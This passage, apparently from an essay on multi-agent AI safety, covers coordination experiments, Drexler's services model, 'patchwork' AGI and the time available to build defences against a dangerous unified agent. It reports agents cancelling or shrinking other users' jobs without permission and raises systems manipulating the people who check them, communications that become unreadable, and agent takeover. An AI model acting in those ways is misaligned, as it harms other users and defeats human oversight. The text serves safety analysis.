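In the first test, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small for all their jobs. Many of their agents never did anything, especially in large groups. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group could score well even when some of its members were treated badly.

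In a fourth kind of test, agents placed group food orders or booked restaurants and trips, and one user made a particular request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. Among the separate agents, the one that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message was in the text it was working from only 47% to 67% of the time. When the researchers reran failed attempts by Opus 5 and required agents to read their messages before paying, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% without this rule.

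Better instructions sometimes let separate agents outperform a single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent at the clinic to book urgent patients for the same day and to act on information from relatives, Opus 5's separate agents succeeded 95.3% of the time, more than the single agent had without those instructions. In the test with the shared computing budget, groups of four and eight Claude agents also beat the single agent once they had a leader instructed to put the most valuable jobs first.

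Most of these failures came from poor coordination, which is a different danger from a system that pursues its own goal. They can still do serious harm, as when a patient who needs urgent care misses an appointment. They also give companies a safety reason to adopt central direction, besides any cost savings. But the single agent in these tests could see every user's request, which competing insurers probably wouldn't allow.

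### General ability spread across a network

A network of services might also become much more capable than any test of its members would suggest. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general ability. Drexler likewise expects general ability to come from a group of services.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice when such an AGI arrived, because developers usually test one system at a time. A better orchestrator could bring it about suddenly by matching tasks to agents more effectively, even if no other agent improved. To detect such an AGI, they suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information.

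Transaction costs therefore matter for safety even if no companies merge. When agents are hard to connect, the network stays sparse. If common standards make connecting them very easy, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. People might then be unable to check the network's actions, either because there were too many or because a capable system had learned to manipulate the people checking. It would also be hard to decide who was responsible for harm that hundreds of agents had contributed to.

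Competition between separate owners can also make safety worse. Suppose a fraud detector with thorough safety checks costs 42 cents a claim and one without them costs 40. If insurers can't tell which is safer, they will buy the cheaper one, and the careful vendor will lose business. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful vendors charge more. They also propose linking each agent to a legal owner, taking deposits that agents lose if they behave badly, and automatically slowing or stopping the market when activity looks dangerous.

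They nevertheless think that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could observe and restrict how agents interact. This supports Drexler's preference for services, but it depends on the agents' communications staying readable, which joint training puts at risk. Their proposals are also untested at the scale they have in mind.

### Time to prepare defences

Even if services are safe, someone may use them to build a dangerous unified agent. Drexler thinks this is likely unless people actively prevent it. But he expects very capable services to exist first, which would allow a period of "unopposed preparation". AI systems could simulate attacks and defences under conditions that favour the attackers. People could then install defences, give them far more resources than seemed necessary, and watch for physical threats. An unfriendly agent that appeared later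 would face a world with comparable abilities and a head start.

Wei Dai asks why there would be such a period. As soon as the services existed, someone could combine them into an agent or have them design one. Drexler argues that services can come before agents, but the plan needs them to come long enough before. Let *g* be the time between the arrival of sufficiently capable services and the first dangerous agent, and let *d* be the time it takes to build the defences. Preparation succeeds only if

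*d* < *g*.

If the defences take three years and someone assembles an agent after one, the world is exposed for two years.

Shah, explaining Drexler's position without fully sharing it, suggested that an agent couldn't take over because it wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it. Wei Dai replied that Drexler would then not need special defences against agents, since ordinary policing and military defence would have to cope with people using the same services. Wei Dai guessed that Drexler expected a long gap before unified agents because they would require conceptual breakthroughs, which his report does say. Shah added that existing training methods produced systems that optimised over limited periods, so it was unclear how to build one with longer-term aims.

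The case for a long gap is weaker than it was in 2019, because language models have made general agents easier to build, as Drexler accepts. Commercial integration could shorten the gap further. A company that already has an orchestrator and jointly trained services has built much of a unified agent, and might only need to give it an open-ended aim. Drexler considers systems built to make as much money as possible a particularly difficult problem.

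His more recent work offers ways to shorten *d*. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that analysts can prepare defensive plans before political leaders want them, and that advanced AI could then help governments build the defences quickly. This would make a late change of policy possible, but the essay doesn't estimate how long the change would take. Some defences could probably be built much faster than others. Programmers can already prove mathematically that certain operating systems are secure, and AI could extend this to more software. Rival governments would probably need longer to agree on how to inspect each other's weapons, even with excellent advice.
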